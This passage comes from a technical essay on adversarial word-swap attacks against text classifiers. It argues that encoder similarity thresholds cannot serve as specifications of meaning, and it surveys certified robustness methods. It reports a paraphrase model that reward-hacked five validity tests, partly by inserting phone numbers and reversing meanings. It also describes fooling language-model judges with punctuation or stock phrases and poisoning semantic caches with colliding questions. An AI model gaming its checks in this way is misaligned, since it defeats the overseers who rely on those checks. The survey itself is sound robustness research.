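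The antonym attack was much more constrained than the attack on the classifier. It had to replace at least three words, none of them stopwords, with antonyms that GPT-2 would accept. Most words have no antonym in WordNet, and a short sentence may not contain three suitable words. The sentence about the two women, which Morris produced with a minimum of two changes, has only two changed words, so it wouldn't have counted in the experiment. The attack on the classifier could succeed with a single swap and had far more words to choose from. A low success rate for the antonym attack could therefore mean that the encoder is hard to fool or that suitable antonyms are scarce.

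Morris also counts every success of the synonym attack as first-order, which assumes that the swaps keep the meaning. Chiang and Lee's results make that doubtful. Most of the WordNet synonyms in PWWS's attacks had the wrong sense, and the encoder didn't distinguish them from the right ones, so many of the successes counted as first-order were probably second-order.

Comparing the two attacks also can't show what share of an ordinary attack's successes are second-order. TextFooler, for example, seldom uses antonyms and mostly changes meanings in other ways. Finding that share requires reading and sorting one attack's successes.

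Morris cites human ratings as support, saying that people judged altered texts from two earlier attacks to preserve the meaning "around 65% of the time". But the TextFooler ratings that Morris and colleagues published averaged 3.28 out of 5, or 65.6%. If the figure comes from those ratings, it is an average rating, not the share of texts that preserved the meaning. Readers in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected more than four fifths of TextFooler's successful attacks.

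### Unrelated texts with high scores

Word-swap attacks leave most of a text in place, which keeps the similarity score high. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, showed that a search can produce high scores without that overlap. They looked for "semantic collisions", which are unrelated texts that a model scores as similar. They had full access to the model, so they could calculate which changes to a text would raise its score. They also barred the search from using the original's content words or the words the model scored as closest to it.

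Two of the target models were trained to recognise paraphrases, BERT on news sentences and RoBERTa, a related model, on Quora questions. When the search was allowed to produce nonsense, about 97% of the results on each collection passed as paraphrases. On the Quora questions they averaged a score of 0.98, whereas real paraphrases averaged 0.90. One string of mostly random words about mortgages and marijuana passed, with at least 99% confidence, as a paraphrase of a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer.

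These models read both texts together and had learned from labelled paraphrases, so they were better prepared for the task than an encoder that turns each text into a vector separately and leaves the attack to compare the two. They failed because nothing in their training resembled what the search produced. A word-swap attack can't go nearly as far from ordinary text, so the 97% doesn't estimate how often such an attack fools its test. But it does show that a high score is good evidence of similar meaning only when nobody has selected the texts for their scores.

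Newer encoders have the same weakness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, studied semantic caches, which save money by reusing a language model's stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Many of these caches use the same test that is used to validate text attacks, a minimum similarity between two vectors. Zhang and colleagues searched for questions that would match an unrelated one, so that another user would receive the wrong stored answer. They report a hit rate of 86% without needing access to the inside of the target's encoder.

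Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on a cache's errors that applies to any yes-or-no test. In terms of altered texts, it is

P(meaning changed | passes) ≥ 1 − P(meaning kept) / P(passes)

If a test accepts 10% of the candidates but only 4% of all candidates keep the meaning, at least 60% of the accepted ones change it, even if the test accepts every faithful one. Any test that accepts more texts than there are faithful ones will accept some that change the meaning, however good its encoder is.

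They also argue that such caches are vulnerable by design, because a cache has to give similar questions similar vectors, while a secure code should change completely after any small change to the text. This explains why attacks are easy but doesn't prove they are unavoidable. An ideal encoder would give paraphrases nearly the same vector, but would give a sentence a very different vector when someone adds "not".

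### Testing newer encoders and judges

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests how close recent encoders come to this ideal. It extends *Sentence Smith* (2025), a program that changes one element of a sentence's meaning while keeping its wording as similar as possible. The extended version negates a statement, swaps who did what to whom, or replaces a word with its antonym or a broader term, such as "penguin" with "bird". An encoder passes if it places a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version.

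None of the encoders passed every time. Negation was the easiest of the four changes to detect. Encoders built on large language models did no better than smaller ones. Accuracy was about 15% to 16% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. Some of the errors come from languages that the encoders know poorly, so the results don't apply directly to English attacks. But the task is easier than an attack constraint's, because an encoder can rank the original first and still give the altered sentence a score of 0.95, which would pass most thresholds.

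These are still averages over examples that nobody chose to fool a particular encoder. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a worst-case measure called the selective gap. For a given text x and encoder E, it is

Δ² = min ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² − max ‖E(x″) − E(x)‖²

where x′ ranges over a list of edits that change the meaning and x″ over a list of edits that keep it. If the gap is positive, some threshold separates the two lists for that text. If it is zero or negative, none does.

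In Morris's film review example, the gap depends heavily on which edits are on the lists. A version with two synonym swaps scored 0.96 and the version with three antonyms scored 0.92. For vectors of length 1, these scores correspond to squared distances of 0.08 and 0.16, so the gap is 0.08 and a similarity threshold of 0.94 would separate the two versions. But changing only "young" to "old" would probably move the vector less than all three antonyms did, and might close the gap. Adding edits to either list can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged, and an attack tries many edits.

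Some recent attacks use a language model as the judge instead. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* instructs its judge to accept a rewritten question only if the original and the rewrite entail each other, no key information is missing, and the correct answer stays the same. These criteria describe sameness of meaning much better than cosine similarity does, and a competent judge following them would surely reject the change from men to women.

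Language-model judges can also be fooled, however. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. On one collection of questions, a model with 72 billion parameters accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, 51% of the time on average. A smaller model from the same family accepted them only 9% of the time, so a larger judge isn't necessarily harder to fool. The same tricks may not work on judges that compare two versions of a text. But measuring a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem, because these responses were nothing like ordinary wrong answers.

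According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, unreliable judges of harmful outputs inflate reported attack success rates, just as an unreliable similarity test does.

### Do several tests together work better?

Suppose three tests each accept 10% of the candidates that change the meaning. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% pass all three. An attack that tries 200 bad candidates then has an 18% chance of getting at least one through, and an attack that tries 2,000 has an 86% chance. Adding tests helps a good deal, but a longer search can cancel the benefit.

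The tests' errors are rarely independent. Word vectors and sentence encoders both learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, so they tend to overrate the similarity of the same pairs. Grammar tests seldom catch a change of meaning. If a grammar test accepts 95% of the meaning-changing swaps, adding it to a similarity test removes only 5% of the bad texts. Tightening one test can also push an attack towards errors that another test misses, as happened when stricter similarity limits led to wrong word endings that LanguageTool didn't catch.

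Using more language models as judges may not make their errors independent either. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find mislabelled sentence pairs, in which one sentence is supposed to be better than the other. A panel of models flagged 1.7% of the English pairs, while native speakers did not support the label in 5.5%. The English sample had only 19 pairs with unsupported labels, so these figures are rough, but no method using language models was worth more than one human judge.

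Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, ran the most direct test of what happens when a search works against several tests at once. They started with a model that paraphrases sentences and trained it further by rewarding it for fooling a classifier. A paraphrase earned a reward only if it passed all five of these tests:

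- A model trained on textual entailment gives less than a 20% probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The two texts' vectors have a cosine of at least 0.8.
- A language model rates the paraphrase as acceptable English.
- Its length is within 30 characters of the original's.
- It doesn't start or end with a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless", unless the original does.

Roth and colleagues added the last two tests after the model got around the first three by writing very short sentences or softening a verdict with a contrast phrase. During training, the model also left out words, inserted phone numbers and changed "fails to hit" to "hit". The researchers call some of this behaviour "reward hacking", meaning that the model earned the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

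Three people then judged whether successful attacks on 41 sentences of financial news had kept the original sentiment. All of these attacks had passed the five tests. The judges had co-written the paper but did not know which method had produced each text.

| Method | Successful attacks that kept the correct label |
|---|---|
| Paraphraser before the extra training | 100% |
| Paraphraser after the extra training | 59% |
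| Strongest word-level attack | 50% |

The five tests were the same throughout, so their reliability depended on how strongly the method producing the texts was optimized to fool the classifier. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained paraphraser fooled the classifier on only 18 of the 41 sentences, and those 18 may have been the easy ones. The word-level attack also drew on different candidates. The extra training still raised the success rate in that setting from 13% to about 80%, and even if only 59% of those successes are real, the true rate is about 47%.

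One of the word-level attacks in the same paper produced a text that passed all five tests. The classifier sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. The attack changed "How can I get some free technical information" to "When can I get some free technical information", and the classifier changed its label from description to number, the category that includes dates, which is the right label for the new question. The contradiction test was little use because a question doesn't state anything for another question to contradict.

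A search can also optimise directly for passing several tests. Song and colleagues first produced nonsense with such high perplexity that a simple filter could remove 90% of it without losing any real news sentences. They then made the search favour text that was both similar to the target and likely under a language model. To catch 90% of these more fluent collisions, the filter would have had to discard 94.9% of the real news sentences. The figure for real Quora questions was 20.5%, so the filter was still somewhat useful there. Zhang and colleagues also included perplexity in their search.

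A test may be more useful if the attack's search doesn't use it. Song and colleagues made collisions for one copy of BERT and tried them on a separately trained copy, where between 39% and 65% still worked. None worked on RoBERTa. A researcher could therefore run an attack with one test and check its successes with an unrelated model. But Zhang and colleagues found that their collisions transferred well between newer encoders, so encoders with different names may still share many errors. The second test would also be applied to texts that had already changed a classifier's answer, which are more likely than other texts to have changed in meaning. Researchers would need to measure its error rate on successful attacks, since its error rate on ordinary paraphrases could be much lower.

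## Why a threshold is not a sound specification of meaning

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. It has to be independent of the program, or there would be nothing to check the program against. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the usual form for neural networks:

for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

Here f is the network, P is the condition that determines which inputs the rule covers, and Q is the condition the output must meet. A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q.

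A text attack runs the same kind of search around one original text. P(x) means that x passes the constraints, Q(f(x)) means that the network gives x the original's correct label, and the rule is that P(x) implies Q(f(x)). A successful attack is a counterexample to this rule, but it shows a fault in the network only if every text that P covers should have that label. If P leaves out some good paraphrases, the rule is still correct for the texts it covers. But if P includes a text whose correct label has changed, a classifier can satisfy the rule only by mislabeling that text.

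The argument that a similarity threshold can't serve as P has five premises:

1. The test accepts some texts that changed meaning and rejects some that kept it, and no threshold corrects both errors.
2. Sameness of meaning carries over along a chain of texts, but similarity above a threshold does not.
3. The verdict depends on things that have no bearing on whether the meaning changed, such as the version of the encoder and the length of the text.
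4. The test takes no account of the classifier's task.
5. The test relies on a neural network that nobody has verified.

The test is unsound if it accepts even one text whose meaning has changed, and the earlier examples include many such texts. The remaining question is whether anyone could repair the test.

### Good and bad texts in the wrong order

Raising the threshold does not help if a text that changed meaning scores higher than one that kept it. This can happen with the simplified encoder that only adds up word vectors. Suppose each synonym below has a cosine of 0.6 with the word it replaces, and each antonym has a cosine of 0, which is as far apart as counter-fitting tries to push antonyms.

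| Text | Meaning | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| This film has excellent acting and a really clever plot | Original | 1 |
| This movie has superb acting and a really ingenious plot | Kept | 0.88 |
| This film has dreadful acting and a really clever plot | Changed | 0.90 |
| This film has dreadful acting and a really feeble plot | Changed | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.88 or lower accepts both the faithful rewording and the review that calls the acting dreadful. A threshold above 0.90 rejects both. Any threshold in between accepts only the unfaithful one. Giving each original its own threshold wouldn't help, because both texts have the same original.

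Real encoders make the same mistake. In an example from Herel and colleagues, the Universal Sentence Encoder gave "so bad" a similarity of 0.90 to "so good" and gave "so tasty" 0.89, which is the wrong order if "tasty" still counts as praise. Such reversals seem to be common, since in Morris's test on PAWS a non-paraphrase outscored a paraphrase about two times in five.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the missing property formally. They call a distance "aligned" with people's labels if, for every input x,

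dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

whenever x₁ has the same label as x and x₂ has a different one. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, you can keep one labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest example. Given a perfect classifier, you can set the distance to 0 for inputs with the same label and 1 for all others. So anyone with an aligned distance for film reviews could label every review correctly by comparing it with one good review and one bad one, and would have no use for BERT.

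The proof doesn't rule out every useful constraint. Alignment covers all pairs of inputs, including reviews of different films, whereas an attack needs the right order only among small edits of one text, and the proof doesn't show how hard that is. Still, researchers who write specifications for neural networks have run into much the same difficulty. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that writing a proper specification for raw inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the whole task. Similarly, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that if engineers could describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, they could program a detector directly and wouldn't need machine learning.

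### Chains of similar texts

If one text means the same as a second, and the second means the same as a third, then the first means the same as the third. Logicians call such a relation transitive. Similarity above a threshold isn't transitive, as three reviews from the table show:

- "excellent acting and a really clever plot"
- "dreadful acting and a really clever plot"
- "dreadful acting and a really feeble plot"

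Each review in the chain has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the next, so each step passes TextFooler's threshold of 0.878. The first and last reviews have a similarity of only 0.80, which fails. Attacks that compare each text with the previous one can therefore end with a text that fails the threshold when compared with the original.

A defender of thresholds could reply that requiring the "same meaning" is too strict, because most rewordings only nearly preserve meaning. Closeness in meaning, like similarity above a threshold, isn't transitive. "Superb" is close to "excellent", which is close to "very good", and a few more steps lead to "passable". On this view, a non-transitive relation models paraphrase better than a transitive one.

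That may well be right about paraphrase, but the specification requires exactly the same label, and having the same label is transitive. Suppose a test collection contains both the favourable review and the hostile one. The mixed review passes the test against each. The specification therefore requires the classifier to label the mixed review both positive, because it is close to the favourable review, and negative, because it is close to the hostile one, which no classifier can do.

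With TextFooler's limit of 0.5 radians, the same conflict can arise between any two reviews with opposite labels if some text is within the limit of both. Such reviews can be up to 1 radian apart, a cosine of 0.54. A better classifier wouldn't remove the conflict, because the rule contradicts itself.

Near-sameness could support a different rule, one that limits how much a program's output changes when a text changes slightly. For example, if a program rates reviews from 0 to 100, we could require that a slight change move the rating by no more than 5 points. Chains of slight changes would then be harmless, because the rule allows many small differences in rating to add up to a large one. But a program that only outputs "positive" or "negative" has to switch between them somewhere, so two very similar reviews may get opposite labels.

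### The same rule on different software

Whether a pair of texts meets the rule "a cosine similarity of at least 0.8" depends on the encoder. The rule accepts a swap of "good" for "bad" with one encoder and rejects it with another. Even a new version of the same encoder can change the result, so that two texts once counted as having the same meaning now count as having different meanings.

Researchers can largely solve this problem by publishing the exact encoder, formula and window so that anyone can reproduce each verdict, but reproducing a verdict doesn't show that it is correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that users already find it difficult to check the correctness of specifications they have written in VNN-LIB, a format that verifiers read. A similarity threshold is even harder to check, because a person who reads "at least 0.878" can't work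 out which texts it covers without running the encoder on them.

Even with the software fixed, the verdict also depends on the length of the text. In the simplified encoder, the favourable review and the hostile one have a cosine of 0.80 and fail the test. Adding "We saw it last Friday evening at our local cinema" to both brings each text to 20 words. They still differ in only two, so the cosine rises to 0.90 and the pair passes. The extra sentence doesn't affect whether the two reviews agree about the film. Encoding only a window of words would catch this pair, but not a change further away.

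### What the classifier is for

A similarity score depends only on the two texts being compared, so it is the same whether the classifier sorts them by opinion, topic or age. Replacing "why" with "wherefore", an example from Morris and colleagues, keeps the meaning but can change the correct label for a program that dates English. Even a perfect test of meaning would therefore be an unsound specification for that program. The same is true for programs that detect slang, identify an author or recognise AI-written text, since their labels also depend on the wording.

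However, this objection applies only to some tasks. If the correct label depends only on what a text means, two texts with the same meaning must have the same label, so a sound test of meaning would also be a sound specification for the task. That condition roughly holds for sorting news by topic or reviews by opinion, the tasks in most experiments on these attacks.

For those tasks, a test of meaning is stricter than necessary. It should reject a rave review in which "two hours" has been changed to "three hours", even though a specification for the task could include that text. Rejecting the text leaves the classifier untested on it, but doesn't make the specification require a wrong answer.

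### A neural network as the standard

In 2020, Morris knew of no field other than text in which attacks relied on a neural network to decide which changes were valid. Attacks on images limited pixel changes, attacks on audio limited distortion in decibels, and attacks on graphs limited the number of edited connections. A clever search can find second-order examples that fool an encoder, but it can't cause errors in a formula that counts pixel changes.

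Gilmer and colleagues anticipated this problem for images. They wanted measures of whether two images have the same content, but some of the best available ones relied on deep neural networks, whose robustness such measures are partly meant to test.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless recommend putting neural networks into specifications. Their example is a network f that drives a car and has to slow down for stop signs. Since nobody can define a stop sign in pixels, they train a second network g to recognise one and write the rule as

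if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can then check f and g together. The researchers advise training f and g on different data to avoid systematic errors, and preferably giving them different architectures. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks.

This is a good answer to the objection that a specification should never include a learned test. Some rules can't be written any other way, and a proof about f and g covers far more images than any test drive. But the proof relies on g to identify stop signs. If g misses one, the rule doesn't constrain f, and the verifier can report success even if the car doesn't stop. An encoder that wrongly accepts a text causes a different problem, because the rule then requires the wrong label.

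Some text attacks also go against the advice on architecture. TFAdjusted uses a version of BERT to check attacks on BERT, and A2T uses DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. An unrelated encoder would reduce the risk that both networks miss the same change, which could hide a real failure. It would do less to prevent second-order examples, which often arise because the encoder makes a mistake that the classifier doesn't.

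*Generate and Verify* (2020) starts from a description of a scene, so it doesn't need to measure similarity between images. A function called a decoder turns the description into an image, and a verifier checks whether the network under test recovers the description correctly. For text, the equivalent would be to generate many sentences from one stated meaning. Someone would still have to check that the decoder's output matches the description.

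### Pixel limits are proxies too

One could object that this holds text to a higher standard than images, since image research has relied for years on an imperfect test, a limit on how far pixels may change. Tramèr and colleagues show how imperfect that limit can be. They looked for small changes that would turn each of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, into a different digit. For each image, a program rotated and shifted images of other digits to find a close match, then moved the original's pixels towards that match as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

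Forty people labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Largest change allowed per pixel | Automated changes that gave a new digit | Changes by hand that gave a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the full range | 21% | 26% |
| 40% of the full range | 37% | 88% |

A classifier that keeps the same label for every change within the 40% limit must therefore mislabel many images that people read as a different digit. One classifier had a proven accuracy of at least 87% within that limit, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of the automatically generated images.

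The ordering problem also affects photographs. Tramèr and colleagues made two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with random noise that nobody would notice. Both versions were exactly the same distance from the original by a common measure, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so no limit on that distance can accept the noise and reject the pineapple.

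The comparison therefore shows that some of the problems aren't special to text:

| Problem | Similarity threshold | Pixel limit |
|---|---|---|
| A bad change can score as well as a good one or better | Yes | Yes, but a very small limit excludes the bad ones |
| A chain of small changes can lead to a different label | Yes | Yes |
| The verdict depends on the software | Yes | No |
| The test takes no account of the task | Yes | Yes, though this hardly matters if nobody can see the change |
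| A neural network decides | Yes | No |

Text similarity thresholds differ from pixel limits mainly in what happens when researchers make them stricter. Even Gilmer and colleagues, who consider pixel distance a poor guide to what people see, accept that a small enough pixel limit is sound.

A stricter similarity threshold still doesn't guarantee that a swap preserves meaning. In the simplified encoder, replacing one word with its opposite passes a threshold of τ in any text with at least 1/(1 − τ) words, which is 50 words for a threshold of 0.98 and 100 words for 0.99. Comparing only a window of text around the swap keeps the length of the full text from weakening the test, but Chiang and Lee used a window and the scores for synonyms and antonyms still overlapped. A threshold high enough to exclude every bad swap might therefore exclude every good one too.

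### What an unsound test is still good for

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that proxies are practical because having people judge every altered text is slow and expensive. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise accepts a limit on a "proxy distance" because imperceptibility is hard to measure in text. A proxy can be useful without being a specification, as long as nobody treats its results as final.

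Finding bugs is the easiest use to defend. An engineer who wants examples of a classifier's mistakes can run an attack, read the results and throw away the bad ones. At the rates in Zhou and colleagues' study, an engineer who read 99 of TextFooler's successes would find about 18 real failures. That is a very poor rate for a specification, but the search could still be worth an engineer's afternoon. Gilmer and colleagues, who are very critical of pixel limits, agree that errors found this way are still errors and worth removing if possible.

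Ranking classifiers is riskier. It may seem that a flawed test treats all classifiers alike, so that the one with the lowest attack success rate is still the most robust. But a bad text counts against a classifier only if the classifier notices that the meaning changed. Suppose that an attack tries the same 100 accepted texts on two classifiers. Half of the texts keep the correct label, and half change it:

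| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly changes its answer when the label stays the same | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Rightly changes its answer when the label changes | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Changed answers that count as successful attacks | 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Classifier A is better on both kinds of text, but B looks more robust. These numbers are invented, but Tramèr and colleagues found a real reversal with images. At the 40% pixel limit, ordinary attacks reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, while Binary-ABS, a defended one, kept 60%. On the automatically generated images that people read as a new digit, the undefended classifier agreed with people 51% of the time and Binary-ABS only 8%. This shows that a classifier can do well on the test partly by ignoring changes that matter, though it doesn't show that Binary-ABS is worse overall, because those images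 are a special selection.

A ranking of classifiers is more reliable if they differ greatly on texts that people have checked, or if the share of invalid texts is small. Researchers could check a sample of the successful attacks on each classifier and correct the success rates before comparing them.

Proxies also make it easier for many groups to work on the same problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues meant the pixel limit as a toy problem. An image close to a labelled one could take the same label, so evaluation would be easy, and a solution might carry over to harder problems. The clear rules led to a great many papers, but the best defences mostly optimised the pixel measure directly and didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack. Similarity thresholds for text could have the same effect, and they also sometimes allow a change in meaning that makes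 the original label wrong.

Chiang and Lee take a similar middle position. They consider the bad texts from existing attacks unsuitable for measuring a classifier's vulnerability, but they value those attacks for exposing weaknesses in the tests. They recommend trying an encoder or grammar checker on abnormal sentences before relying on it.

### Judging an attack by the attacker's goal

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question whether attacks need these constraints. Someone who posts abuse wants the post to get past the filter and still be abusive, and doesn't care whether it resembles an earlier draft. The researchers therefore call limits on similarity and perplexity "unnecessary" for this kind of attack. Gilmer and colleagues had looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make changes that nobody could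 notice, and hadn't found a convincing one.

The proposal applies only to research on security. Chen and colleagues treat such research separately from using altered texts to evaluate models on varied input, explain models' decisions or provide extra training data. They say small changes still matter for training data. In security, they still value quality, since a fluent spam email gets more replies, but they rank it below fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries.

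Judging attacks this way solves some of the problems with thresholds. Someone deciding whether a message is still abusive only has to read that message, not compare its meaning with the original's. Chains of similar texts are therefore not a problem, and adding a harmless sentence to both versions can't raise a score. The standard also depends on the task. An altered spam email has to remain an illegal or time-wasting message, and an altered fake review has to remain untrue.

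But someone still has to decide whether the harmful meaning survived. Chen and colleagues had three people rate altered texts from 0, if none of it survived, to 2, if all of it did. On abusive messages, BERT-Attack averaged 0.35 and TextFooler 0.87. On one collection of abusive tweets, BERT-Attack fooled the classifier 57% of the time and TextFooler only 10%. Without the ratings, BERT-Attack would have looked more dangerous, even though it removed more of the abusive meaning than TextFooler did.

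Automating those ratings would bring back the original difficulty, because a program that could always tell whether an altered message was still abusive would itself be a perfect version of the filter being tested. A researcher who wants to know whether a classifier treats paraphrases alike has no attacker's goal to use as a criterion, and still needs to establish that the two texts mean the same thing.

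## What robustness certificates do with these constraints

When an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier of one-sentence film reviews to resist one attack that introduces typos. Under that attack, the classifier labelled 74.9% of the reviews correctly. The researchers then tried every combination of up to three typos, and the classifier labelled every version correctly for only 25.8% of the reviews.

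A robustness certificate is a proof that no search can succeed. It concerns one text x, its correct label y and a perturbation set S(x), which contains every altered version of x that a given set of constraints allows. It guarantees that

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

where f is the classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which researchers can prove this. The guarantee covers every text in S(x), whether or not the text keeps the meaning of x, and no text outside it.

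### Why certifiers leave out the sentence encoder

Checking every version of a text becomes impractical as the text gets longer. If a text has 10 words, and each can stay the same or change to one of 8 candidates, there are 9¹⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion. A program that checked a million per second would finish in about an hour. But the full-length film reviews used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) have a median of 10³¹ versions, which would take the same program about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. Certifiers therefore need a compact description of the set of versions and a way to reason about all of them at once.

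A list of permitted words for each position compactly describes which texts are allowed, whereas a sentence-encoder threshold, such as a cosine of at least 0.878, only provides a way to test a given text. Whether one swap passes can also depend on the others. With the simplified encoder that only adds up word vectors, replacing any one word of a 39-word news report with an unrelated word passes a threshold of 0.95, but replacing any two fails. To use the threshold, a certifier would have to work out which texts the encoder, a second neural network, accepts, as well as how the classifier labels them.

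A certifier can instead ignore the threshold and prove that the classifier keeps the original label for every combination of candidate words, including those that would pass the threshold. The drawback is that the classifier must then keep that label even on texts the threshold would rightly reject. None of the three certifiers below uses a sentence encoder to define its set of allowed texts.

### Fixing each word's options in advance

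Jia and colleagues started from the constraints in Alzantot's genetic attack, including its lists of up to 8 counter-fitted neighbours per word. That attack recalculates the allowed substitutes for a word from the current, partly altered text, so one swap can allow or forbid another, and a word can change several times. Jia and colleagues call the result a "hard-to-define attack surface".

They also checked how far repeated changes could lead by grouping all words connected by a chain of neighbours. One group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

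To avoid this, they compute each word's options once, from the original text, and let each word change only once. A neighbour w of the word at position i stays on the list if

log P(passage with w) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5

where the passage includes up to six words on each side of position i, all of them from the original text. A swap can therefore make the passage at most e⁵, or about 148, times less likely. S(x) contains every combination of the words on these lists. The language model never scores the combinations themselves, so two replacements that each suit the original may not suit each other.

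### How interval bounds cover every combination

Jia and colleagues prove their certificates with interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition. It works in three steps:

1. For each position in the text, it takes the vectors of all the permitted words and finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. It works through the network layer by layer, using the ranges from one layer to calculate ranges for the next. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, for example, it uses the top of the range for each positive weight and the bottom for each negative one.
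3. It compares the ranges of the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, the text gets a certificate.

The first step needs each word's options to be independent of other changes, because it builds each box from one word's list alone. Suppose an attack could change "films" to "movies" only after changing "made" to "delivered". A box can't represent that condition, so it would have to include "movies" in every case. If a word could be changed repeatedly, the box for "good" might have to include "bad".

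The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no permitted word. Suppose "good" has the vector (2, 1), "great" has (3, 0), and a classifier adds the two coordinates and outputs "positive" if the sum is above 2.5. Both words score 3. But the box runs from 2 to 3 in one coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the other, so the sum can range from 2 to 4. The classifier labels both words correctly, but the method can't certify it because that range extends below 2.5.

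Jia and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to keep these ranges narrow. The table shows their results for one type of network on full-length film reviews:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly in every permitted version must lie between the values in the last two columns. This share is known to within a percentage point for the network trained with interval bounds, but could be anywhere from 0.1% to 7.9% for the ordinary network.

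### Limiting the number of swaps

For their synonym tests, Huang and colleagues took candidates from the paraphrase database that also supplied synonyms for counter-fitting. They kept only candidates with the same fine-grained part-of-speech tag as the original word and allowed at most three swaps per review.

Separate boxes for each word can't express a limit of three, because they allow every word to change at once. Huang and colleagues instead start with the vectors for the original text, x, and for every text with one swap. If three swaps change the vectors by d₁, d₂ and d₃, the text with all three has the vectors

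x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = ⅓[(x + 3d₁) + (x + 3d₂) + (x + 3d₃)]

A text with three swaps is the average of three points, each made by stretching a single swap to three times its size. The shape whose corners are the original text and all the stretched swaps therefore contains every text with up to three swaps, and interval bounds can start from that shape.

The limit kept each review's set to at most 5,136 texts, so the researchers could also check every text. A classifier trained with the bounds classified every version correctly for 76.5% of the reviews, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training. The stricter part-of-speech test still allowed some bad swaps, such as changing "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution" in a description of a film.

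Huang and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors as the classifier's own word vectors, which placed synonyms closer together and so made the shapes enclosing them smaller. As a result, the share of reviews that the bounds could certify rose by up to 33.2%.

### Certifying by random substitution

Interval bounds become looser with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they are too loose to be useful for BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoid the problem by treating the classifier as a black box and using only its outputs.

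They allow a word to be replaced by any word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector. They describe no language-model filter, and every word in the text may change. They then build a new classifier around the old one. The new classifier makes many copies of the text, replaces the words in each copy at random, and outputs the label that the old classifier gives most often. The replacements come from a pool of up to 100 words connected to the original word by chains of synonyms.

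The proof depends on how much the pools overlap. If "film" and "movie" have nearly the same pool, random copies of a text look much the same whichever word it contained. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of its pool that word i has in common with any of its permitted replacements. Changing all n words can then change the probability of any label by at most

1 − q₁q₂…qₙ

A text gets a certificate if the correct label's lead over the runner-up is more than twice this amount. If ten words each have an overlap of 99%, the amount is 0.096, so a lead of 0.2 is enough. If the overlap is 90%, the amount is 0.65, so the lead would have to be more than 1.3, which is impossible.

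Larger pools overlap more, but they also make different texts harder to tell apart:

| Maximum pool size | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises the method for connecting many words with unrelated meanings. These connections probably caused the drop at 1,000.

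This certificate is also statistical, because Ye and colleagues estimate the probabilities from a sample of random copies. They can set the risk of wrongly certifying a text to 1%, for example, but not to zero. The certificate applies only to the new classifier that takes the vote, so using the original classifier alone gives no guarantee.

### Certified accuracies since 2019

These are the certificates for word swaps in film reviews, with the best accuracy that each paper reports:

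| Certifier | Permitted replacements | Words that may change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Up to 8 counter-fitted neighbours, filtered by a language model | All | 74.2%, full-length reviews |
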